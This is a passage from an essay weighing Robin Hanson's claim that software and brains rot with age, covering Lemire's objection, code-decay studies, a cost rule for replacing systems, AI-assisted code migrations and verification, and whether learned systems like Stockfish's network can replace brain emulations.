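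Callard asked why programmers don't make each change in a way that avoids the dependence. Hanson said he had no good answer, but that people who write a lot of software see it happen. One likely reason is that a quick patch takes less work than a tidy solution. If so, how fast software rots depends partly on how much owners will pay to prevent it. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that some designers report having stopped the rot, but he thinks they mostly had small systems, stable surroundings or "crazy amounts of redesign effort".

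### Lemire's objection

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), argued that software becomes more flexible as people work on it. His main example was Linux, the core of an operating system, which Linus Torvalds first wrote for PCs with Intel's 386 processor. It now runs on phones, televisions and supercomputers. Much of the internet relies on the Apache web server, whose name is a pun on how heavily programmers have patched it. Lemire also writes programs using parts of Java that date from 1998 or earlier, and finds that years of updates have made them more flexible. If old software grew rigid, he argued, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server.

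Lemire accepts that neglected software stops working. An old application may fail on a new version of Windows because nobody has updated it. But he thinks updates themselves do no harm, because software is modular. Nobody could remember all of Linux, which has over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers. But if a phone makes no sound, a programmer can probably find the fault in a sound driver a few thousand lines long.

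This explanation is awkward for the legacy argument even if Lemire is right about Linux. Programmers have kept Linux flexible by replacing it piece by piece, and Lemire guesses that very little of the original code remains. Hanson's second premise is that a brain can't be divided into useful pieces. Lemire thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can take away a person's sight but not their ability to walk. But evidence from injuries doesn't show that engineers could replace a part.

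### Architecture and content

Hanson replied to Lemire almost a year later by distinguishing a system's content from its architecture. Content is what people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and architecture is everything else, though he accepts that they differ only in degree. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. On this account, Linux and Java could grow large and old because their core architecture suited a stable problem and stayed the same.

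Hanson expects people to start again when conditions call for a different architecture. Lemire had said that some companies were leaving the Oracle database because it was not designed to run on thousands of cloud servers. He insisted that Oracle itself had not got worse, and said that programmers, especially young ones, like to start from scratch largely because they find writing code more fun than reading it. Hanson took Oracle as an example of an architecture that no longer fitted, and said that people start over far too often for youthful self-indulgence to explain it.

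The distinction is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Hanson defines architecture by how hard it is to change, so nobody can tell beforehand which parts of a program are architecture. He can say that people changed only the content of an old system that stays flexible, and that the owners of an abandoned one needed a new architecture. A researcher could test whether the same part becomes harder to change as content accumulates around it, by choosing a program's core parts at the start and recording each year how much other code each change to them affects.

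A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that an architecture can fail in two ways. People may spoil it by bending it to support particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough for the new job. For example, highly general code is ugly in C because the language's designers didn't plan for it, not because years of patches spoiled the language. Oracle's trouble in the cloud looks similar. It shows that an old design can stop suiting new needs, but not that adapting the design made it fragile.

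Lemire and his critics also meant different things by "flexible". A reader named Alex observed that in the earliest versions of Linux, anyone could freely change an interface between two parts. Now hundreds of device drivers and thousands of programmers depend on the old interfaces. Lemire answered that keeping old interfaces is a choice, and that Linux can do far more now than it could then. Both were right, because Linux has become useful for more jobs while its basic design has become harder to change. Experience could likewise enable an em to do more kinds of work but make it slower to adopt a new way of working.

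### Measurements of decay

Meir Lehman studied programming at IBM in 1969 and later turned his findings into "laws of software evolution". *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces how he revised them. In the 1978 version, the first law is that a program in use must keep changing or become less useful, until its owners judge a replacement more cost-effective. The second is that continual change increases a large program's complexity "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it".

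Together, the two laws come close to Hanson's hypothesis. But Lemire could reply that Linux falls under the second law's exception because it has had plenty of that work. Lehman based the original laws on a single system, IBM's OS/360. He later limited them to programs that are part of human activities, whose requirements change as people's lives do, and excluded programs that only have to meet a fixed specification. The requirements of most paid work also change. According to Herraiz and colleagues, most of the apparent exceptions to the laws come from open-source software, which includes Linux and Apache.

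The best direct test of whether software decays is *Does Code Decay?* (2001), in which Eick, Graves and colleagues analysed the change history of a telephone switching system more than fifteen years old. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The researchers called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be. They focused on one subsystem of about 2,500 files, for which they had records of some 27,000 changes.

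The chance that a change touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. The subsystem had also begun with two groups of modules, and programmers seldom changed modules from both groups together. By 1996 the groups were no longer distinguishable. Eick and colleagues measured the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them, and found that it fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989, and then only to 3.6 by 1996. Nearly all of the fall came in one year, which is odd for gradual ageing and may reflect a burst of new features.

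A telephone system illustrates what Hanson means by architecture. Its designers had assumed that each customer's phone would stay in one place. When wireless phones arrived, programmers had to work against that assumption, and changes of this kind tend to make later changes harder too.

Still, the researchers found no "dramatic, widespread decay". Even in 1996, about 95% of changes touched a single file, and part of the increase since 1989 may reflect the subsystem's growth. Older code also had fewer faults, about two-thirds as many as otherwise similar code a year younger, because most faults followed large, recent changes. The changes that caused decay also added features that made the system more valuable, so its owner could reasonably keep it even as new features became harder to add.

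The system was a success, so it may be a lenient test of whether software decays. Andre Vellino, a reader of Lemire's post, recalled that similar software at the telecoms company Nortel became more brittle as it grew. Programmers there would copy a colleague's feature, along with its hidden bugs, and modify the parts they understood. The two cases suggest that software does decay, but at a speed that varies a lot with how programmers work.

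### When an em grows old

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applies his hypothesis to individual minds. He guesses that after a few subjective centuries, an em would be too inflexible to compete with younger ems and would have to retire. Nobody has lived that long, so he has no direct evidence for the figure. If a typical em experiences a century or more in the time the economy takes to double, an em's working life would last two or three doublings at most. Ems as a group could last longer only if employers had a supply of younger ones.

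A firm could maintain a supply of flexible ems by storing a scan of a 25-year-old and starting a fresh copy whenever an older one became too set in its ways. The stored scan has no experiences, so it does not grow rigid. A commenter on a post by Hanson described doing much the same with yeast, going back to a frozen stock after the cells had doubled 50 to 100 times. The firm would lose what the old em had learned, but it could train one fresh copy and then duplicate it, paying for the training only once.

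The insurer could not save its 1985 program by reinstalling the original version, because that would remove forty years of patches along with the rules they added. A young em could relearn the rules from manuals and colleagues, so ageing threatens ems less than it threatens old programs.

Restarting young copies helps only if the brain's ability to learn has not decayed. Hanson thinks that what people learn over a lifetime slowly rots, but he sees "little evidence of rot" in the older, evolved systems that they learn with. He attributes this to the long time over which evolution organised those systems in a small space. People with much the same inborn brains have taken up farming, factory work and programming, which also supports his view.

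In his later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson names some generalist species as a clear exception to the usual pattern of rot, since they seem to stay adaptable for eons even though individual animals age. He reasons that if all species rotted, life would eventually have lost its ability to adapt. He doubts that evolution found an easy way to prevent rot, and thinks it more likely that some lineages kept preventing it despite the heavy burden while the others died out. One commenter asked how to distinguish this from luck, since a species that happens to leave many descendants in different niches has more chances to be lucky again.

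Humans are arguably a generalist species too. If Hanson is right about such species, a stored scan would no longer undergo the selection that kept its ancestors adaptable. That doesn't matter while people leave the design alone, because an unchanged design cannot rot. But Hanson expects people to modify ems modestly over time, and by his hypothesis a long series of modifications should make the design more fragile. People could go back to the original scan, but they would lose the improvements.

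A design can also fall behind without decaying. Another commenter gave the example of Blogger, an old blogging service that had changed little and looked outdated only because people could compare it with a newer one, Medium. A young scan's knowledge or inborn abilities could become outdated.

Outdated knowledge is the easier problem. If the em era lasted only a year or two of calendar time, every young adult scanned during it would have grown up before it began. But a firm might scan a child and raise the em at a thousand times human speed, giving it twenty years of experience in about a week. Hanson expects em children to be rare, but a few would be enough because employers could copy them once they grew up.

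Such an em would know the new world but have the same inborn brain as its ancestors. If the best-paid jobs came to require keeping thousands of facts in mind at once, no upbringing would give an em that ability. Engineered AI could then replace a 20-year-old em as easily as a 300-year-old one.

### Ageing as biological damage

Ems may not age the way Hanson expects. About one in three people who reach 90 have dementia. Lemire blames much of the mental decline of old age on physical damage to the brain, which loses neurons and connections and becomes inflamed. He doesn't expect this damage to affect an AI, and an em's makers would have no obvious reason to simulate dying cells. One of Hanson's commenters noted that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, even though their tasks never change, and asked why the brain should decline for a different reason.

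Hanson says it is far from obvious that all decline comes from ageing cells. He thinks learning probably gives a brain more and more interconnections, which make it less flexible, as dependencies do in software. Lemire also suggests an economic reason for older people's inflexibility, since someone who can already make a living has less to gain from new skills. An em might be inflexible for the same reason even if its simulated cells never aged.

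The commenters argued about scientists who cling to old theories. One said that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems falls by only about five IQ points per decade, too little to explain such stubbornness. Another replied that a top scientist is at most 10 or 15 points ahead of ordinary researchers, so a few decades of decline would remove the advantage. Neither point shows whether experience or damage causes the stubbornness, because an old scientist has more of both than a young one. An em that ran for a century without simulated damage would be a much better test.

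Damage is clearly the better explanation for dementia, and it may explain much of the milder decline too. If damage explains nearly all of that decline, experienced ems could keep their jobs for longer than a few centuries. That would strengthen Hanson's forecast that ems would persist, but it would also mean that brains are less like old software than he thinks.

### Replacements that also rot

Hanson guessed in his book that the em era might end when people learned to redesign brains substantially. In his later post on decay, he adds that the era could last longer if the redesigned minds must also resist rot. He suggests that the first workable version of a system usually rots, and that finding one that doesn't may take much more work. He expects code written by other programs to rot even faster than code written by people.

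This would prolong the use of ems only if employers needed a replacement that lasted. Software users often manage without one. Hanson says in his conversation with Callard that Google rewrites nearly all of its software every three years. In the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he observes that half the companies in the S&P 500 were not on the list twenty years ago. He thinks replacing old firms keeps society healthy and that old software may need to be replaced too.

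An engineered AI that became rigid after three years could therefore still displace ems if its makers could cheaply produce another. Employers would already be used to replacing old ems with fresh copies. The difficulty of building minds that don't rot would protect ems mainly in jobs where replacing a worker is expensive.

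## When a rewrite pays, and what AI-written code changes

An owner who notices that a system is decaying still has to decide whether replacing it is worth the cost. Hanson's fourth premise is a claim about that cost. He writes in his post about cells that the future "might not be willing to fund the enormous search" for something very different from a human mind and much better. But whether the future would fund the search depends on the savings it would bring as well as its cost.

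### A rule for replacement

A simple rule is to replace a system when

N × s × A > F / p

Here N is the number of running copies and s is the yearly saving on each copy. A is the discount factor, which converts a yearly saving into its value today. F is the cost of one attempt at replacement, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The rule divides F by p because attempts can fail. If p is one half, the owner pays for two attempts on average. In the examples below A is 7, roughly the value today of a dollar a year for ten years at 7% interest.

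Suppose a company has one payroll system, and a new one would save it $2 million a year. Those savings are worth $14 million today. If each attempt to build the new system costs $20 million and has an even chance of working, the expected cost of trying until one works is $40 million. The company should keep the old system, even if everyone agrees the new design is better.

Now suppose firms run a billion copies of one em, and a better design would save only $100 a year on each copy. The savings are worth $700 billion. Firms could justify spending up to $7 billion even on an attempt with a one in a hundred chance of success.

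Most of the best-known legacy systems resemble the payroll system. The IRS, for example, runs only one Individual Master File, so it can't spread the cost of a rewrite over thousands of users. Ems appeal to employers largely because they are easy to copy, but copying also makes it worthwhile to fund a large search for their replacement. The analogy is therefore weakest for the minds that employers copy most.

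The risk of failure matters as much as the price. If a replacement for the IRS's Business Master File halved the system's operating cost of $332 million a year, the savings would be worth about $1.16 billion. The replacement's estimated price is $1.25 billion, slightly more than the savings even if the project is certain to succeed. If it has only a 50% chance of success, the expected cost rises to $2.5 billion, more than twice the savings. Price and risk together explain the system's long life fairly well, although price alone seemed a poor explanation.

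A large N also makes improving the existing design more worthwhile, so it doesn't always lead to replacement. Linux runs on an enormous number of machines, and programmers have kept changing it instead of starting again. But Hanson's third premise is that people can change a brain only modestly. If he is right, owners of ems could improve the existing design only a little, and a new design would be their main way to get large savings.

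The discount factor would be much smaller in an em economy, which favours keeping ems. If investments doubled in value every month along with the economy, saving a dollar a year forever would be worth only about 12 cents today. The savings across a billion copies would then justify spending $12 billion on a rewrite instead of $700 billion. But the number of copies would probably grow too. If it also doubled every month, that growth would cancel the discounting, and ten months of savings would be worth about $83 billion.

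But a billion ems would do many kinds of job, and a system that could replace them as tax clerks might be useless for negotiating contracts. Suppose each kind of job needs its own replacement system, at the payroll system's expected cost of $40 million. If replacing a copy saves $100 a year, replacement pays only in kinds of job that employ more than about 57,000 copies. Engineered AI would then replace all the ems if they were spread evenly across 10,000 kinds of job, with 100,000 copies in each, but none of them if they were spread across 100,000 kinds, with 10,000 copies in each.

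Some jobs would be more common than others, so engineered AI would probably take the common ones first and leave many of the rare ones to ems. This fits Hanson's expectation that neither kind of software would win everywhere. But rarity protects ems only if each job needs a separate project. If one method works for many jobs, its developers can weigh the cost of creating it against the combined savings.

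### The growth objection

The objection that economic growth makes old design work cheap to redo, which a commenter raised under Hanson's post about cells, depends on a sum. Suppose the economy has always doubled at a steady rate, and count output during the latest doubling period as 1. The earlier periods produced 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so output over all of history is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

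If output doubles every period, each period produces as much as all earlier periods combined. So if people keep spending the same share of output on design, they will do as much design work in the next period as in all of history before it. If they spent only a hundredth of that share on redoing old designs, they would still match all past design work in fewer than seven doublings, because output over seven doublings is 127 times all earlier output.

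The commenter used this to explain why cells are a poor precedent. Evolution had already done a huge amount of searching by the time multicellular animals appeared, and its total effort grew slowly afterwards, so repeating the search for a cell would have taken a very long time. Economic effort grows quickly, so people can overtake the work of the past. The commenter thought entrenchment might become more plausible later, when people are spreading slowly through the stars.

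Hanson thought the commenter was assuming that people would soon have enough design power to redo everything biology has done since life began, and he expected them to have much less. He also replied that moving away from existing standards would be hard to coordinate, and that he was speaking only about the early AI era, when people would be strongly tempted to use legacy systems that work. He conceded that such systems might have less influence in the very long run, but doubted that anyone could talk sensibly about that far ahead.

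The commenter then said that the calculation was mostly about economic output, and agreed that people would want to take as much as possible from biology at first. That leaves little disagreement about brains in the early period. The growth objection does more damage to Hanson's fifth premise, because people designed firms and law, and a growing economy can redo human work much sooner than evolution's. Hanson's better defence there is the coordination problem, since one firm can't profitably rewrite the law for itself, however rich the world becomes.

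Estimates of the computation needed to reproduce evolution's search are very uncertain. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution. To finish in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range is ten trillion times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron would need.

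A million H100-class AI chips perform roughly 10²¹ operations per second. The low estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution's search is ten billion times that, or about 33 more doublings, so Hanson is right that nobody could soon repeat the search by brute force.

However, these figures don't show that engineers would need a search of comparable size, as his premise requires. Most of evolution's computation went into insects and other animals without human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid much of this waste, though they couldn't say how much. Today's language models already draft contracts and write software, and their developers trained them with a tiny fraction of the computation in even the low estimate. Evolution's computation is better treated as a rough upper limit on what engineers would need to find another design than as a forecast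 of it.

### What AI migrations cost

For ordinary software, AI is already changing both F and p. Slashdot's *Google Reports Halving Code Migration Time With AI Help* describes several projects in which Google's engineers had help from a language model. In one, they migrated 5,359 files from one version of a testing tool to the next in three months, modifying 149,000 lines. They kept about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. In another, they lengthened the ID numbers in Google's advertising software from 32 bits to 64. In most cases a person had to undo at least some of the model's changes, but the engineers estimated that AI had halved the time the work took.

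If AI halved the cost of an attempt to $10 million, the company with the payroll system still should not replace it. At even odds, the expected cost of a successful replacement would be $20 million, more than the $14 million the savings are worth. If AI also raised the chance of success to three in four, the expected cost would fall to $13.3 million and the company should replace the system.

*At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) describes a larger project to prepare much of Google's code to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors the company already used. By December 2026, Google had ported about 60,000 packages, which account for around 75% of its servers' processing time. When a program fails to build or fails a test on the new processor, an AI agent tries to repair it. Engineers first tested the agent by undoing 245 changes that people had made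 without AI and having it try to repair the results. It fixed failed tests 30% of the time, and newer models have raised the rate on the evaluation set to 73.5%.

Moving a program to a new processor is much easier than writing a new program that does the same job. Google has the source code, and it has tests that show whether a repair has worked. Its engineers expected trouble from differences between the processors, but they spent most of their time on tests, build systems and configuration files.

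A less favourable case is a system for managing shopping malls that has been in use for over two decades. It is written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had an AI agent rewrite 12 of its features, about 36,000 lines of code, in a modern language. Alves, who maintains the system, first went through the old code by hand and listed 331 business rules and database operations. The agent then rewrote each feature without human feedback, and Alves checked how many of the listed items still worked the same way.

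| Complexity of feature | Features | Average time | Average cost | Items that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 | 47% |

The job took the agent 59 minutes and cost $50.29. At the same price per line, the system's core of 819,000 lines would cost a little over $1,100, but the program would be missing many rules. Of all the items, 70% matched and 100 did not. Only six of those 100 were things the agent had tried and got wrong. It had left out nearly all the others, such as data imports, reports and checks scattered among the old program's input forms.

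The old program emailed a manager about a purchase request and kept the request pending until the manager approved it. The new one created the request without sending the email or waiting for approval, an omission that would matter a great deal to a business. Hidden rules like this protect old systems from being replaced, because someone trying out the new program might not notice that a rule is missing.

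Alves and colleagues used an earlier model than today's best and gave it one try, so a team with a current model and some human feedback should do better. But their results show that the cost of a rewrite now lies mainly in finding out what the old code did and checking that the new code still does it. That work took a skilled engineer with years of knowledge, while writing the code cost fifty dollars. F for such a system has fallen a lot, but much less than the price of writing code.

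### The COBOL episode

IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February 2026, their largest one-day drop since October 2000 (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL. IBM makes most of the mainframes that run COBOL programs and also charges clients to modernise them. Oreskovic (2026) called the sell-off a "panic" in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*.

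Anthropic argued that companies had kept their COBOL because modernising it took large teams of consultants, who spent years working out what the old programs did. Heise's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* reports Anthropic's claim that AI could do this expensive work while people supervised, so that a modernisation would take quarters instead of years. Malik's (2026) *IBM Defends After 13% Anthropic-Fueled Stock Drop* reports IBM's reply that such tools don't address the "fundamental engineering challenge" of running critical systems at scale.

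Both companies had a commercial interest, and share prices reflect investors' expectations, not how many banks have replaced their systems. IBM's reply is reasonable, since TSB's new platform failed even though the data had moved to it safely. But the reply is incomplete, because Anthropic was also right about the cost of working out what old programs do, which accounts for much of F in a system whose programmers have retired.

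AI can also make old systems cheaper to keep, as Michael Faulkender argued about the IRS. If he is right, AI reduces both the cost F of a replacement and the yearly saving s from it, and some owners will use AI to keep their COBOL for longer. Ems might benefit less, because nobody yet knows how to edit a brain the way AI can edit COBOL.

### Code written by code

In his post comparing brain code with other code, Hanson predicted that code written by programs, which he calls "code-cubed", would be more modular, less well organised and quicker to rot than code written by people. A person who concentrates on a piece of code uses a whole, well-integrated brain, so the result should be coherent. A program is less integrated than a brain, writes much faster and has plenty of empty memory, so he expected it to keep adding new code instead of finding a better way to organise the existing code.

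His example was compiler output, which programmers replace after each change to the source and don't try to edit. A commenter added the code that programs generate from the layout of a database. Programmers regenerate this code whenever the layout changes and hardly ever edit it by hand. These examples fit the prediction but don't test it very well. People discard such code because they can produce more of it with almost no effort, and would discard it even if it were well organised.

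Language models are a better test, because programmers keep and edit much of the code the models write. Edward Anderson, a management professor at the University of Texas, says in Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* that AI tends to create more technical debt per line than experienced engineers do, because it learns from existing code, including its defects. Technical debt means shortcuts that make later changes more expensive. Anderson and his colleagues interviewed dozens of programmers but did not track what happened to the code.

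Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, did follow it. They tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. AI agents had contributed some of the lines, and people had contributed the rest. They compared the two kinds within the same project because some projects change all their code more often than others. They also gave every contribution equal weight so that a few very large ones would not dominate.

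Programmers modified the agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than people's. By the end of 2025, they had modified 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. The rates did not differ in the first two weeks, and most of the gap appeared after 90 days. When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bug fixes made up a similar share of the commits that modified each group's lines, 35.6% for the agents' and 32.5% for people's.

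These results don't support the prediction of faster rot, but other researchers have found some signs that agents' code needs more fixes. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed more corrective maintenance. In another study, programmers followed 3.7% of agents' contributions with a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's.

A larger difficulty in using these results to test Hanson's claim is that software rots when it becomes harder to change, and Rahman and colleagues measured how soon people changed it. Code can go unmodified because it works well or because everyone is afraid to change it. Gurov makes the related point that counting every modification suits a study of how long code stays as written, but not a study of removal. The AI-written code in Rahman and colleagues' study was also less than a year old. A proper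 test would follow AI-written programs for several years and measure how much other code each change affects, as Eick and colleagues did for the telephone system.

Hanson's reasoning may not apply to language models. He expected generated code to be poorly organised because the program that wrote it would be modular and less integrated than a brain. But a language model, like a brain, mixes memory with processing. If integration makes a good programmer, his theory gives less reason to expect bad code from language models than from the code generators he had in mind.

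### Proofs, specifications and minds

A rewrite is much less risky if the owner can prove that the new program is safe. Programmers can do this by formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof about what a program will do. Until recently, this took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

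Claude worked from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, and Claude then wrote the proof. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

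The proofs are about compiled code, the machine instructions that Hanson considers hard to learn from. AI can evidently establish useful facts about object code, using about 33 lines of proof for each instruction in a typical program. But the facts were narrow, since a library that never crashes can still calculate the wrong answer. An employer would want to know much more about a mind than whether it will crash.

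Claude came closer to proving correctness for one program, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data. It proved that the program conforms to a public document that defines the compressed format. Anyone could write a new version and prove the same thing about it, without making it resemble the old one. Nobody would have to understand the old version to trust the new one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which someone has to write and which may leave out something that matters. If the owner of the shopping-mall system forgot to specify that a manager must approve each purchase, even a correct proof would not reveal the mistake.

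Nobody has a complete specification for a good manager or negotiator, because much of an experienced worker's value is in handling cases that nobody thought to write down. It can also take a long time to find out whether the work was good. A payroll company can run last year's data through a new program and compare every payment by the end of the day, whereas a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute five years later. Both problems make p hard to estimate for a replacement mind and keep the cost of checking high even when the replacement itself is cheap.

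An engineered AI would be easier to check against ems than against human workers. A firm could give a thousand copies of an em the same old case and compare their decisions with the AI's. It could choose cases whose outcomes it already knew. But where the ems and the AI disagreed and the outcome was unknown, someone would still have to judge which was right.

The difficulty of specifying a job would therefore protect ems best in work where people can't easily tell good results from bad ones. Law, planning and management include a lot of such work, and Hanson expects brains to keep these jobs, among others. Where results are quick and clear, an employer could test a replacement thoroughly without a full specification, and engineers could use the same results to train one without writing the rules.

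## The objection that learned systems need no rewrite

Engineers who train a replacement for a worker can avoid most of what makes a rewrite expensive. When an AI agent rewrote parts of the shopping-mall system, the code cost fifty dollars, and the hard part was finding out what the old program did. If a training procedure can pick up a brain's skills from examples of its work, nobody has to find that out. The objection has four steps:

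1. Rewriting an old system is expensive mainly because people have to work out what it knows and state it again in new code.
2. A learned system gets its competence from examples, feedback or practice, so nobody has to state it.
3. Most of the work that employers pay brains to do produces examples or feedback, or allows practice.
4. Engineers can therefore replace a brain without paying the cost that protects old code.

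The objection does not dispute Hanson's second and third premises. It accepts that a brain may be as tangled and obscure as he says, but denies that this makes it expensive to compete with. Training adds a third way to the two Hanson described to Horgan, rewriting a program and emulating its machine. Engineers who train a system neither understand the old program nor copy it, but they need to recognise good output.

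A trained system usually matches its examples only approximately. An approximate match is good enough for most jobs, but it makes training a poor way to replace the IRS's Individual Master File. The objection is therefore stronger when applied to replacing brains than to replacing the old software that inspired the analogy.

### Software 2.0 and the bitter lesson

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave an early version of the argument in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). He used the term to mean learned systems, for which a person chooses only the goal and the rough structure of a neural network. Karpathy observed that for many real problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing the program. He accepted that the result would be hard to understand, and expected people to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate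 one they didn't.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge of the task into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook it once computers became cheap enough. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Hanson's view is similar, but he concludes that people should reuse those contents, while Sutton concludes that they should build methods that can find them instead of trying to write them down.

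Sutton's examples are all tasks with a clear score, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, so they are weaker evidence about management. But his argument explains why hand-written code was a misleading guide to what artificial code could do. Hanson describes programmers imagining what a small section of code will do, editing it until the imagined result is right, and occasionally running a test. This works best when the code is modular and its concepts have sharp boundaries, because the programmer can then predict what each section will do. A training procedure runs the whole network on data and adjusts all of it at once. Nobody has to predict what any section does, so the network doesn't have to be modular.

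Hanson also says that people do their most general thinking step by step, with the whole brain adding up many small contributions at each step. That is a fair description of a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, adding up contributions from across the network to choose each one. Hanson thought the brain's integration had taken eons to evolve, but training takes months to produce something that at least resembles it.

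### How a network replaced hand-written chess code

Stockfish, a free chess program, shows how training can replace code that experts spent years refining. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. For over a decade, Stockfish's developers wrote this function by hand. It combined concepts such as king safety and pawn structure, and volunteers tuned it by running enormous numbers of test games.

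In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that did the same job as the old scoring function. They trained it on millions of positions that Stockfish had already scored by looking several moves ahead with the old function. The network learned to predict those scores without a search, so it could become better than the old function. In tests of tens of thousands of games, the new version gained about 90 points of Elo, the standard measure of playing strength. At that difference, the stronger player scores about 63%, counting a draw as half a win.

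The developers kept the old function unchanged for five releases, in case some of its ideas proved useful to the network. None did, and in July 2023 they deleted it. By then it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and the developers estimated that deleting it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points.

Nobody had to explain or translate the old rules. The old function was also far easier to work with than a brain, since its developers had readable source code and excellent tests, yet it lasted only three years after its replacement arrived. Hanson can point out that the developers used the old code to train its successor, so part of its competence survived, and that they kept their hand-written search. He can also point out that a program can play a chess game in seconds with a clear result, while few employers could test a manager that way.

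### Three ways to learn a brain's job

Engineers who want a system to do what a brain does can train it on the task itself, on records of people's work, or on recordings of brain activity.

| Method | What the system learns from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task directly | A score for each attempt | Scores that come late or are unclear |
| Imitating people | Records of what people wrote or did | Situations that the records don't cover |
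| Training on brain recordings | Measurements of activity in brains | Measurements that are still coarse |

AlphaZero is the purest example of direct learning because it learned nothing from human players. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes how it learned chess from the rules and games against itself. After nine hours and 44 million games, it beat a version of Stockfish that still used the hand-written evaluation function, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6. But a system learning to do a lawyer's work could not practise on 44 million real disputes, and simulating a dispute well enough to learn from would require a good model of the people in it.

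Imitation avoids that problem because people have already left records of their work. Language models begin this way, learning to predict the next fragment of human-written text. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin makes imitation the main reason not to expect an em economy. The essay takes its title from a short story about the first man to have his brain scanned, whose copies work as drivers, translators and report writers. Belkin observes that today's AI already does many of these tasks at least as well as the fictional copies, and that nobody needs to simulate a human "in order to distill what humans do".

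Belkin says that a simulated brain would carry "legacy code" from its evolutionary past, and sees this as a reason not to use one. Brains did not evolve for present-day work, and Belkin compares using them to write software with using people to do long division. The comparison goes further than the evidence, because long division is a narrow task with an exact method, and much paid work is neither. It is still a useful correction to Hanson, who treats the amount of evolution behind the brain as an advantage without asking how much of it produced abilities that employers want.

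A system that learns by imitating an expert can make far more mistakes in a long task than its error rate per step suggests. Suppose it copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time at each step, but its first mistake puts it in a situation the expert never got into, where it keeps making mistakes. In a task of *T* steps with an error rate of ε, it will make about ε*T*²/2 mistakes on average, which is 5 in a task of 100 steps. If it could recover after each mistake, it would make only ε*T*, or 0.1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they showed how to avoid most of the problem by letting the system act and having the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches.

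That remedy is expensive when the expert is a busy person. In an em economy, a firm could run a hundred copies of its best negotiator to correct a trainee system around the clock. It could also record everything its ems read, wrote and decided. Some skills, such as a manager's sense of when to drop an argument, leave no record today, but the firm would at least have a record of what the manager did. An em economy would therefore produce good material for training the systems that replace ems, unless ems had the legal right to refuse.

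Training on brain recordings is the least developed of the three. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. An employer wouldn't need that understanding, because engineers could train on recordings without a theory if the recordings carried useful information about how an expert reaches a decision. People trying to build ems would also collect many recordings of parts of brains long before they could run a whole one, so engineered AI could benefit first. Once ems existed, their owners could record every simulated signal, which no scanner can do with a living brain.

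A system can imitate a brain's output without reproducing what happens inside the brain. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan 2026) describes a brain-imaging study that compared people with language models on sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". When meaning depended on word order, the models organised it quite differently from people. Such differences may sometimes cause failures in unfamiliar situations, as Hanson might hope, but employers pay for work, so the differences matter to them only if they affect that work.

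### What learned systems can do now

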